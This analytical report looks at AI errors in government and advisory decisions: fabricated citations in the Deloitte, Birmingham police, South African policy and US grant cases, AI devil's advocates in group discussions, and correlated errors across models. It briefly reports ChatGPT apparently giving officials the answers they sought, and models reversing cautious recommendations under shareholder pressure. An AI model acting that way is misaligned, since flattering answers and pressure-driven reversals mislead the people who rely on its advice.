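Deloitte checked again after the journalist's enquiry and found more errors. It then told the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations that the corrections did not change its findings or recommendations. That is plausible for the analysis of the software, which probably did not depend on a book about administrative justice, but Deloitte was judging its own work. The department's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records that a further corrected version replaced the first corrected version in February 2026, so the earlier check had apparently missed some errors even though the people doing it knew what kind of mistake to look for.

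Deloitte's accounts of its own checking are hard to reconcile. In September it told the finance department that staff had reviewed the AI output in line with company policy. In an October letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". It repaid A$97,587 of a contract that was worth A$440,000 according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025).

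### The football match that never took place

Checking a fixture list would have exposed the best-known error in the British case. On 16 October 2025, Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, which advises the city council on public events, decided to exclude supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa. West Midlands Police had recommended the ban, mainly because of disorder when Maccabi played in Amsterdam in 2024. The group agreed to reconsider on 24 October, and the police gave it a written report that mentioned a November 2023 match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place.

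An interviewee told Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, that the match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant (Cooke, 2026, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*). The force had an intelligence unit that could have checked the claim. But Cooke found that senior officers approved the report even though some of its material had bypassed the unit and the commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing it.

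The Sunday Times checked the report's claims about Amsterdam with the Dutch police and published their objections in late November. Finding the source of the false match took longer. According to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs on 1 December that it came from "social media scraping". On 6 January he blamed a Google search and said that the force did not use AI. He corrected this in writing six days later, 80 days after his force had submitted the report. The committee saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that staff had not initially told Guildford about it.

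The false match cannot have caused the ban, because it first appeared eight days later. The police watchdog IOPC (2026) says the 24 October report underpinned the decision, which does not fit the inspectorate's dates. The group did use the report when it reconsidered, though. However, the Home Affairs Committee found that police had also used an AI search for some of the information in a letter they sent on 10 October, before the ban. One of the letter's questionable claims was that "people were thrown into the river" in Amsterdam. The Dutch police told Cooke that one person ended up in a canal, and that he was a Maccabi supporter.

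AI therefore probably contributed to the case for the ban, but its errors are hard to separate from human ones. The police also reported that the Dutch had deployed 5,000 officers, which Guildford later called a "professional assumption". Dutch commanders put the number at 1,200. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had affected the force's assessment. Officers may have failed to check Copilot's false claims partly because the claims agreed with what they already believed.

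The council had formal authority over the match, but much of the real power to decide lay with the police. Cooke wrote that the force argued for the ban so emphatically that the group had "little or no option but to accept" it. The committee criticised the group for not questioning the evidence, since the events in Amsterdam were on public record.

### South Africa's draft policy on AI

South Africa's communications department published a draft national AI policy for public comment on 10 April 2026, after the cabinet had approved it. According to Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*, an organisation called Article One wrote to the minister, Solly Malatsi, on 24 April about problems with the draft. The next day the news site News24 reported that at least six of the draft's 67 references were fictitious. Malatsi withdrew the draft on 26 April.

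Two suspended officials later acknowledged using ChatGPT to edit the document without disclosing it. It is less certain that ChatGPT invented the references. The department's director-general said the references came from a Chilean document that officials had translated from Spanish, but she would not confirm that it contained the fictitious ones. Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026) quotes Malatsi as calling unverified AI citations "the most plausible explanation".

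The policy was still a draft, so the errors did not lead to a bad rule, but they did delay the policy. The department does not expect to publish a new version for comment until January 2027. Outsiders found the problem in about two weeks, much faster than in the Deloitte case, perhaps because the department had invited the public to read the draft closely.

### When ChatGPT supplied the reasons

In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, which funds scholars and writers. In her ruling, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, federal judge McMahon (2026) describes how officials chose which grants to cancel. The endowment's staff had already rated grants for any connection with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which the president had ordered agencies to stop funding. Justin Fox, of the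 cost-cutting Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), then took the grants that the staff had marked "not applicable" and looked for reasons to cancel them.

Fox gave ChatGPT a short description of each grant and asked whether the grant related "at all" to DEI, requesting a yes or no and a brief explanation. He did not define DEI, and he and his colleague Nate Cavanaugh did not read the grant applications. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced building codes, a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs, and a project to recover damaged ancient manuscripts. Its explanation for the last was that the manuscripts offered insight into "Jewish thought".

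According to the Authors Guild, one of the plaintiffs, McMahon thought that ChatGPT might have inferred from the repeated requests what the officials wanted and supplied it. This fits Allen and Peterson's finding that models shift their estimates towards the user's preferred conclusion. But the wording of the question may be enough to explain the result. Asking whether something relates "at all" to a broad, undefined idea sets a very low threshold, which would produce many false alarms even from a neutral model.

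Grant recipients sued, and Bloomberg Law's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* reports that the officials admitted in sworn testimony that they had used ChatGPT. Judge McMahon blocked the grant cancellations in May 2026, 13 months after they took effect. She ruled that they violated free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them, so the ruling did not depend on whether ChatGPT's labels were accurate.

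If the staff's "not applicable" ratings were right, people had judged these grants correctly before AI was involved. But it is not clear how many grants officials cancelled because of ChatGPT's answers. The endowment's acting chairman testified that the aim was to start again with "a clean slate", so officials might have cancelled many of the same grants without ChatGPT. They may have used it mainly to justify a decision they had already made.

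### Comparing the four cases

| Case | What AI contributed | Who let it through | Who exposed it | Time taken | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | False citations and errors in a court summary | Deloitte's reviewers, then the department | An academic, through a journalist | 49 days from the report's date | None, according to Deloitte |
| West Midlands Police | A fictitious match and some claims about Amsterdam | Senior officers, then the advisory group | A newspaper, MPs and the police inspectorate | About 30 days for the press to challenge the report, 80 for the force to admit using AI | The match appeared after the ban, but some AI-sourced claims came before it |
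| South African AI policy | Probably the fictitious references | The department, then the cabinet | News24 | 15 days from publication | Withdrawal of the draft and a delay of about nine months |
| US humanities grants | Reasons for cancelling grants | DOGE officials | Grant recipients, through a lawsuit | 13 months until the ruling | Supported the cancellations, perhaps without causing them |

In the first three cases, people who had to approve or rely on the work did not know that AI had produced part of it. Rishniw complained that Deloitte had apologised for badly transcribed references without telling her department that AI was the cause. Disclosure would have shown reviewers which parts to check most carefully, but they would still have had to check them. Malatsi similarly told South Africa's parliament that institutions need systems that can check what staff submit, instead of relying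 on staff to admit that they used AI.

Checking the references would have caught many of these errors and requires little expertise. A library catalogue would have shown that Crawford's books did not exist. Checking whether a real article supports a claim takes longer because somebody has to read it.

False citations can also be more serious than they look when nothing else supports the claim behind a decision. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) describes a lawsuit over new conditions for American grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. The health department cited seven studies in support of teaching "body literacy". A lawyer for the plaintiffs found that two did not exist, and that three were attributed to the wrong journals and did not support the claims. The judge called such errors "a hallmark of AI-generated citations", but nobody has established that the department used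 AI, so the case is not in the table. By law, three quarters of the money had to go to programmes that rigorous evaluation had already shown to work. Without real studies, the department had no evidence that body literacy met that test.

### The errors that never became public

Errors that internal reviewers catch before publication do not become scandals, so the public cases include only errors they missed, however good the reviewers are. These cases therefore do not show that outsiders are better than internal reviewers at finding errors.

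The number of scandals does not reveal the detection rate either. Suppose two ministries each produce 1,000 reports with AI, and 100 of each ministry's drafts contain a serious error. One ministry's reviewers catch 90 of the errors, and outsiders notice half of the remaining ten. The other ministry's reviewers catch only 50, but its reports are obscure and outsiders notice a tenth of the rest. Both ministries end up with five scandals, since

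scandals = reports × share with an error × share that reviewers miss × share that outsiders notice.

A newspaper reader sees only the result on the left. More scandals could mean that reviewers have become careless, or just that organisations are using AI for more reports or journalists have learned to check footnotes.

Public cases also overrepresent errors that outsiders can easily prove. An outsider can prove in minutes that a book does not exist, but may never be able to prove that a forecast relied on an unreasonable assumption. Outsiders also need access to the document. Deloitte's report was on a government website, but a consulting firm's advice to a company about a merger is normally confidential. In the humanities case, the officials' use of ChatGPT came into evidence only through a lawsuit.

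Cases in which AI finds an error that people missed have the same problem, probably in a stronger form. If a model flags a false figure in a draft audit, someone corrects it, and the published audit contains no trace of the mistake that could prompt an inquiry. The successes that do become public are likely to come from software suppliers, or from agencies that want to justify buying the software, and they have little reason to publicise the model's false alarms. Collecting scandals and success stories therefore cannot show whether AI causes more errors than it catches.

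An organisation could learn more by having staff and a model check the same set of its own drafts separately. Suppose the staff find 12 real errors and the model finds 10, with six on both lists. The staff have found six of the model's ten, or 60 per cent. If they are equally good at finding the other errors, their 12 are also about 60 per cent of the total, so the drafts contain about 20. Together the staff and the model have found 16, so both have missed about four. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish are in a lake. The four errors that only the model found would be documented cases of AI catching what people had missed, and the six that only the staff found would show what the organisation would lose by relying on the model alone.

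The estimate is too low if staff and the model tend to find the same easy errors and miss the same hard ones. For example, both would probably notice that a cited book does not exist but might miss an unstated assumption in the draft.

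## Can an AI devil's advocate help a group hear objections?

A mistake can still reach the final decision if the person who noticed it says nothing. Suppose three senior naval planners and a junior shipping analyst meet to discuss the plan to escort gas tankers to Taiwan. The analyst suspects that no insurer will cover the tankers. But all three planners like the plan, and one of them will write the analyst's next performance review, so the analyst keeps quiet.

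Psychologists call this compliance. People agree in public while disagreeing in private, to avoid punishment or earn a reward. The pressure grows with the number of people who hold the opposing view, up to about three, and then levels off. Anonymous comments offer little protection in a meeting of four, because everybody can guess who wrote a comment from its subject.

The traditional remedy is a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against the group's preferred view. Schweiger's business students produced better assumptions when they had to attack a proposal, so assigned criticism can work. But Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, point to two weaknesses found in earlier research. Dissent is most persuasive when the critic believes it, and appointed critics often don't. They may also worry about losing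 the group's acceptance, which gives them a reason to go easy on the plan. A further limitation is that they can't raise an objection that a colleague has kept secret.

An AI has no career to protect, so it can object at no cost to itself. Whether anyone listens is another matter.

### Three seniors and a junior

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, recreated the junior analyst's problem with 96 Korean adults in 24 groups. Each group had three "seniors" and one "junior", chosen at random, and spent 20 minutes in a text chat deciding whom to promote or which contractor to hire. The instructions encouraged the seniors to protect the company's stability and the junior to seek bold results, so the junior usually disagreed with the others. The seniors also believed that they would decide whether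 the junior received extra pay, although everyone was paid the same.

Every group held one discussion without AI and one with it. In half the groups, the AI produced only its own counterarguments. After every eight turns, or about two comments per member, GPT-4o summarised the majority's view, expressed some agreement, and then gently raised a doubt, usually as a question. A filter blocked remarks too similar to earlier ones.

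In the other groups, the junior could also send the AI a private objection, which it paraphrased and posted as its own opinion. When the junior sent nothing, the AI kept producing counterarguments. The seniors did not know about the private channel, so they could not tell which objections came from a person.

The table gives the juniors' average results. The first four rows are ratings from 1 to 7.

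| | No AI | AI's own counterarguments | Counterarguments plus restated objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt comfortable expressing opinions | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Satisfied with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Satisfied with the outcome | 3.83 | 5.08 | 3.25 |
| Felt they had influenced the outcome | 3.54 | 4.08 | 2.42 |
| Messages sent | 15.0 | 13.5 | 15.2 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

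The first row measures psychological safety, the feeling that one can speak up without being punished for it. Counterarguments alone made juniors more satisfied but did not make them feel safer. The private channel made them feel less safe and less satisfied than they did without AI, although *Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), an earlier description of the software, had presented the channel as a way to increase psychological safety.

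The evidence for counterarguments in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) almost certainly comes from the same experiment as the 2026 paper. The 2025 paper reports on 48 people in 12 groups. Its safety ratings with AI have the same averages and spread as those in the 2026 counterargument groups, to two decimal places, for both juniors and seniors. Some of the interview quotations also recur under different participant numbers. The two papers therefore count as one experiment, in which only 12 juniors used each version of the AI.

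In the earlier paper, those 12 juniors gave an average safety rating of 3.67 without AI. The average for all 24 juniors without AI was 4.25, so the 12 who used the private channel must have averaged about 4.83. The safety rating therefore rose from 3.67 to 4.08 with counterarguments, which is not a significant change, and fell from about 4.83 to 3.17 with the private channel, a larger fall than the table shows.

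### Why the private channel backfired

Lee and colleagues conclude that the private channel to the AI increased juniors' participation but made them feel less safe. The evidence for the increase is weak. Juniors sent no more messages than before, and although they typed about 130 more characters, the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The seniors, who did not know about the channel, also typed more, so the junior's share of the group's text rose only from about 26 to 28 per cent. If the character count includes private messages to the AI, those alone could explain the increase.

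The AI may still have encouraged some juniors to write more. One senior thought the junior spoke more willingly because the AI seemed to be on the junior's side. Juniors had another reason to type, since they could raise an objection with the AI as well as with the group.

The fall in safety is easier to explain. When the seniors ignored an objection that the AI had restated, the junior who raised it knew that their own idea had been rejected, which was not the case when the AI had invented the counterargument. One junior had expected the AI to win the idea more recognition and felt "a little intimidated" when it did not. The junior could not defend the idea without revealing whose it was, and would have received no credit if the seniors had liked it.

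The AI also spoke only once every eight turns, so an objection could appear after the conversation had moved on. Juniors had to follow the discussion while deciding what to tell the AI, and they reported more time pressure than the seniors did. Some also disliked the AI's wording, including one who said it had expressed the idea too formally.

When the AI only offered counterarguments, juniors were no longer alone in dissenting and did not face these burdens. One said the AI's dissent made them feel less like the only person who stood out. But the final choice matched the seniors' preference about 80 per cent of the time across the experiment, and Lee and colleagues report that the AI left decisions largely unchanged. Seniors therefore kept most of the influence, even when the junior enjoyed the discussion more. The experiment cannot show whether this led to worse decisions, because neither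 task had a right answer.

### Challenging the group or challenging another AI

Chiang and colleagues asked 350 people in 120 groups, mostly of three, to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each group judged eight real cases whose outcomes the researchers knew, with a recommendation from a prediction program. The researchers had deliberately trained the program without data on Black defendants with few previous offences, and it was right about only 37.5 per cent of such cases in the experiment, compared with 62.5 per cent of the others.

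Some groups worked without a devil's advocate. The rest had one based on GPT-3.5, which challenged either the group's initial majority view or the program's recommendation. It either posted three short criticisms at the start or took part in the whole discussion. In the interactive version, the model checked whether each new message contained an argument, then whether that argument supported the view it was meant to challenge, and replied only if both were true.

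Of the four designs, only the interactive advocate that challenged the program significantly improved accuracy. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, which is at most about 7 percentage points, or roughly half a case in eight. The result was barely significant (p = 0.047). If none of the four designs had any effect, the chance that at least one would pass the usual 5 per cent test could be nearly one in five.

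The gain also came mainly from cases involving the kinds of defendant the program had been trained on. None of the designs significantly reduced how often groups followed the program's wrong recommendations, which are the main cases where an organisation would want an advocate. Challenging the group's own majority had no significant effect on accuracy. Chiang and colleagues suggest that the model's arguments were too weak to change people's minds, or that being contradicted made members less willing to talk. A current model would probably argue better than GPT-3.5, but contradicting members could still make them less willing to talk.

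The groups with the most accurate decisions were the least happy with their work. They rated the usefulness of their teammates' information at 3.82 out of 5, compared with 4.41 in groups without an advocate. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, satisfaction rose while decisions stayed much the same.

### When each member knows something different

Juniors may also stay silent because they do not realise that their information matters. The naval planners know how many escorts are available, an energy official knows how long the gas will last, and the shipping analyst knows about the insurers. Psychologists study this problem with hidden-profile tasks, in which the best option becomes clear only when members combine what each knows. Groups tend to spend their time discussing facts that everybody already has.

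In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 281 groups of five to choose between three imaginary cities for a sporting event. With one point added for each advantage and one subtracted for each drawback, the best city scored 6 and the runner-up 2. But the researchers distributed the facts among members so that the runner-up looked best to each of them. Groups received no help, a single reminder to share information, a human facilitator without special training, or GPT-4o as a facilitator. The AI posted a message every 90 seconds, with instructions to draw out everyone's information and keep track of pros and cons, but it did not argue against the group.

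The AI got people to share more information, mainly by involving the least active members. But neither the AI nor the human facilitators significantly improved the final choice.

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) obtained a more favourable result in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*. They asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. After each message, GPT-5 scored how helpful it would be to summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member or argue for an alternative. It took the highest-scoring action if the score exceeded 70 out of 100. In some groups it addressed everyone, and in others it sent each member private messages. It never saw the candidates' ratings, so it could not simply supply the answer.

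All three members chose the right candidate in 32.6 per cent of groups without AI and in 56.5 per cent of groups with either version of the AI. The remaining groups either agreed on the wrong candidate or did not all agree. Readers can separate these two kinds of failure using the published odds ratios for unanimous votes.

| | No AI | Private messages | Messages to the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
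| Unanimous and right | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| Unanimous and wrong | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Split vote | 23 | 9 | 8 |
| Share of unanimous groups that were right | 65% | 70% | 68% |

The AI mainly turned split votes into unanimous ones. Most of the additional agreement was on the right candidate, which helps a group that has to agree. But unanimous groups were only slightly more likely to be right than before, and a few more groups agreed on a wrong candidate, though that increase could be due to chance. A minister therefore has little reason to trust a unanimous committee more because an AI took part. The counts also do not show how many of the split groups already had a majority for the right candidate.

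The devil's advocate may not have caused this improvement, because nearly every participant saw a summary, most also saw a counterargument, and Córdova and colleagues did not test the two separately. Groups in which the AI addressed everyone revealed an average of 2.3 privately held facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 without AI. Groups with private messages revealed 1.9, which was not a significant increase, but they chose correctly as often as the groups in which the AI addressed everyone, so sharing more facts cannot fully explain the improvement.

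This AI may have improved the outcome, when the one in Alsobay and colleagues' experiment did not, because it was a newer model, chose when to speak, and could argue against an early consensus. The easier task may also have helped. Each member's information favoured a different candidate, so presumably one person began with the right one and no majority favoured a wrong one. In the city task, everybody began with the same wrong favourite.

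Facilitation failed in the city task, the one that more closely resembles a meeting where the whole staff shares a hidden assumption. Nobody has yet shown that an AI advocate can help such a group correct its error. A direct test would give Córdova and colleagues' system to groups whose members all start out wrong, and switch off the counterarguments in half of the groups.

### Can a group ignore an objection because a machine made it?

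People can ignore an AI devil's advocate, and some of the seniors in Lee and colleagues' study admitted doing so. One said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." In Chiang and colleagues' experiment, most participants engaged with the advocate's questions, but some groups ignored or mocked it when it repeated itself or asked about facts that nobody had.

This can be consistent with the evidence that people trust AI recommendations too much, because a recommendation looks like the result of an analysis, whereas a devil's advocate objects because somebody told it to. Suppose one plan in five has a serious flaw, and a junior analyst objects to 30 per cent of flawed plans and 5 per cent of sound ones. By Bayes' rule, the analyst's objection raises the chance of a flaw from 20 to 60 per cent before anyone has considered the argument. An objection from an AI that objects to every plan leaves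 the chance at 20 per cent. The seniors therefore had good reason to give little weight to the fact that the AI disagreed, but no good reason to dismiss its arguments unread.

By hiding the junior's identity, the private channel also hid the useful information that someone in the room believed the objection. A label such as "from a member of this group" would restore this information, but in a group with only one junior it would also reveal who raised the objection. The label might work in a committee of twenty, or if the AI collected objections from a whole department before the meeting.

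Who makes an objection matters less when the group can check it. In one of Chiang and colleagues' groups, the advocate pointed out that a defendant was 21 and not a juvenile, which anyone could confirm from the file. Similarly, if the advocate asks who will insure the tankers, a planner can call an insurer. A warning that Beijing may be more determined than the planners think is much easier to dismiss, because they have no such way to check it.

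None of these experiments shows how much it matters whether an objection is labelled as a person's or an AI's, because none presented the same objection both ways. Several of Lee and colleagues' participants said they might have paid more attention to a human. *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026) has a design that could help measure such effects. Its AI takes part in discussions with a preference hidden from the other members, so the researchers can track when people accept or resist its contributions.

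Lee and colleagues suggest requiring the group to respond to each counterargument before it votes, for instance with a short reply from every member. They have not tested this, and members might give empty replies such as "noted". For the escort plan, the chair could ask which insurer has made an offer and when, and send the answer to the president with the recommendation, even if the answer is that nobody has asked an insurer.

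## What happens when many advisers consult the same models?

A group that answers every objection can still miss a flaw if all its members prepared with the same model. Suppose five departments separately estimate how long Taiwan could keep its gas-fired power stations running during a blockade, and each asks the same model how much gas rationing would save. All five arrive at about three weeks, and the president takes their agreement as confirmation, even though every estimate relies on the same guess about rationing. Correlated errors are mistakes that several advisers tend to make together because they share a source, method or model.

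### How many opinions are five advisers worth?

Suppose n equally accurate advisers estimate the same quantity. Each adviser's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two advisers have correlation r. The variance of the sum of their errors then consists of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ². Averaging the estimates divides the sum by n, which divides its variance by n²:

variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] / n² = σ²[1 + (n − 1)r] / n.

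The average of m independent advisers would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r].

| Correlation between errors | Five advisers are worth | Fifty advisers are worth | Upper limit for any number of advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 50 | None |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.96 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 1.24 | 1.25 |

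At a correlation of 0.5, going from five advisers to 50 adds less than a third of an independent opinion. Five advisers with equal shares would count as five under the Herfindahl index, whatever the correlation.

The formula also leaves out any bias that all the advisers share. If every department expects rationing to save more gas than it will, and so overestimates by four days on average, the combined estimate will be about four days too high however many departments contribute.

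A group of advisers fails to catch a flaw in a plan only when all of them miss it. If each of five advisers misses a flaw 20 per cent of the time and their misses are independent, all five miss it 0.2⁵, or 0.032 per cent, of the time. If all five copy one source, they all miss it 20 per cent of the time.

Most real cases lie between these extremes. Suppose that no adviser's sources mention 5 per cent of the flaws, so all of them miss these flaws, and that each adviser independently misses about 16 per cent of the rest. Each adviser still misses 20 per cent overall, and the correlation between any two advisers' misses is only about 0.21. But all five advisers miss the same 5 per cent of flaws, more than 150 times the rate for independent advisers. If the flaws instead ranged gradually from easy to hard to detect, all five might miss only about 1.2 per cent with the same correlation.

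Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that for three or more models, the correlations between pairs cannot determine how often all the models fail together. An agency that wants to know its advisers' common blind spots therefore has to count the cases in which all of them were wrong.

### Do models from different companies make the same mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same company matched more often, and so did pairs of accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company. Goel, Strüber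 and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that accounts for the probability each model assigns to each answer, and also found that mistakes became more similar as models improved.

Some of this similarity may come from the questions. People, like models, would tend to choose a well-written wrong option. If the official answer is wrong, good models that all answer correctly will appear to share a mistake, and such cases make up a larger share of the apparent errors of a model that makes few real ones. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) lists flawed questions as one possible explanation for the confident wrong answers that GPT and Claude models shared on a science test. It compared only 46 questions, and the excess of matching errors over chance was not statistically significant.

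In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula for effective opinions to nine models from seven developers. The models judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the most common answer among 100 people as correct for each pair. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72 per cent of the time, compared with about 94 per cent in a simulation of equally accurate but independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time.

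The sentences were often ambiguous, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings that differ from the majority's. But even on the pairs where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were also equivalent to fewer independent judges, between four and six, although the estimate uses the same answers that defined what was correct.

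Open-ended questions may produce more joint failures than multiple-choice tests. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and all 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2 per cent. A standard statistical model based on correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.1 per cent. Chen also asked 79 graduate-level science questions in two formats. At least one model answered each question correctly when given multiple-choice options, but all the models got the same ten questions wrong without them. Part of the difference is luck, since among dozens of models one will probably guess the right letter, but strategic questions rarely come with a list that includes the right answer.

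Forecasting is closer to strategic analysis than sentence classification is. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula above, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, though Spiro puts the figure at 1.3.

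This correlation is weaker evidence of shared misconceptions than it seems, because Spiro measured each error against an outcome of 0 or 1. Suppose an event has a 50 per cent chance of happening, and three forecasters make independent errors of about 20 percentage points in estimating that chance. All three will usually be too low when the event happens and too high when it does not, so their measured errors would have a correlation of about 0.86 even though they share no misconception. Spiro contrasts the models with human forecasters, whose errors correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, but takes those figures from earlier research instead of measuring them on the same questions.

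All three models overestimated the chance of a "yes" outcome, by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points, so averaging their forecasts would not remove that bias.

Spiro also tested whether the models had influenced human forecasters, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. The human forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but they also moved towards the truth, and after allowing for that Spiro found no significant influence. The test had only about a 23 per cent chance of detecting an influence as large as the one it estimated, so this is weak evidence that there was none. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to follow a chatbot, whereas a minister's staff may have more.

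### Do models also recommend the same strategies?

Much strategic advice can't be checked against known correct answers, so researchers measure how similar the models' answers are. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models for every request in a set of open-ended requests. The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight models on average, whereas they would all have come from one model if every model had a distinctive style.

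*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) disputes this evidence. Answers to the same request resemble each other partly because they concern the same subject. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, 20 to 32 per cent still exceeded the similarity score that the earlier paper had treated as convergence. The pairs in the earlier paper exceeded it two to three times as often, so a shared subject may not explain all of the similarity, and the critique leaves open whether the "hivemind" is real.

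A study led by Esade Business School in Barcelona, which its researchers summarised in the Harvard Business Review as *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, tested the business advice that models give. According to Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, the researchers ran 15,000 simulations with seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Each simulation offered a choice between two strategies, such as long-term or short-term growth, or using technology to replace workers' tasks or to augment their work. The models usually clustered around the same option, and in many cases rewording the request or asking for pros and cons did not change the preference. The researchers attribute this to the good and bad associations that words such as "augmentation" and "commoditization"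 carry in the training data.

Rogelberg reports the direction of these preferences but not their size. The models' agreement does not prove bias, because one option may have been better in most of the scenarios. The clearest test would change the facts of a case until the unfashionable strategy was plainly right, for instance by giving the company only three months of cash, and then count how many models recommended it. If all seven still recommended long-term growth, a board that consulted three of them would get the same bad advice from all three.

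Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, examines how developers narrow the advice that a model gives. Alignment is the training by which a developer steers a model towards chosen values, such as safety and honesty. The behavioural feasible set is the range of recommendations that the model can realistically produce after this training. Park defines it as all the patterns of recommendation within a distance κ of the model's usual pattern. The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. If a model normally recommends an option with probability p, then making it indifferent between two options requires a κ of at least

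−½ ln[4p(1 − p)].

This value rises from 0.51 when p is 0.9 to 1.61 when p is 0.99, so a strong default is much harder to reverse. A customer can rewrite the instructions, but the developer's training largely determines κ.

Customers cannot observe κ, so Park tested whether models changed their recommendations under pressure. Each of the 20 scenarios had a cautious option and a more commercial one. In one, contamination in a food factory is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can halt production or continue and monitor. Park asked for 50 recommendations without pressure, then 50 more under each of three pressures: a demand for shareholder returns, a financial crisis, and a threat from competitors. A reversal means that a model favoured the cautious option without pressure but chose it less than half the time under pressure.

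| Model | Scenarios in which it first favoured caution | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before alignment | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B after alignment | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (9%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (2%) |

The contrast between the two Llama versions overstates how much useful flexibility alignment removed. In the ten scenarios where the original version favoured caution, it did so only 58 per cent of the time on average, so a slight push could reverse that preference. With 50 answers per test, chance would turn a 52 per cent preference into a minority about a third of the time. The added pressure included no new facts about the contamination, so a company might want an adviser that keeps recommending a halt when shareholders complain, but Park's test counts that as rigidity.

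The answers given without pressure are more relevant to a company that consults two suppliers. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each chose the cautious option in all 1,000 of their answers. If both would recommend a halt at almost any factory, their agreement gives the board little information about the factory in question. Under pressure, in the scenarios about harm to third parties, GPT-5 mini reversed its recommendation in seven of nine tests, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in one.

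Alignment also changed whose interests came first. Park asked both Llama versions to rank five groups in eight business decisions, such as how to cut costs. The original version ranked shareholders first 69 per cent of the time and customers 8 per cent, while the aligned version ranked shareholders first 28 per cent of the time and customers 42 per cent. The rankings remained about as unequal as before. A company that adopts such a model takes on a hidden assumption about whose interests matter most, and so does any competitor that buys the same model.

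### Can different prompts, suppliers or data restore independence?

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* found that changing the prompt makes answers more varied, but this does not necessarily make their errors more independent. When Kohli reworded the instructions or reversed the order of the possible answers, the nine models were still equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Asking them to reason step by step reduced the figure to 1.9. Kohli did not try assigning different roles to the models. An instruction such as "assume that the insurers refuse" could still bring out a neglected premise, which is a different task from the sentence classification Kohli tested.

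Using several suppliers helps less than their number suggests. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for two reviewers with error rates p₁ and p₂, whose errors have correlation r. The share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + r√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

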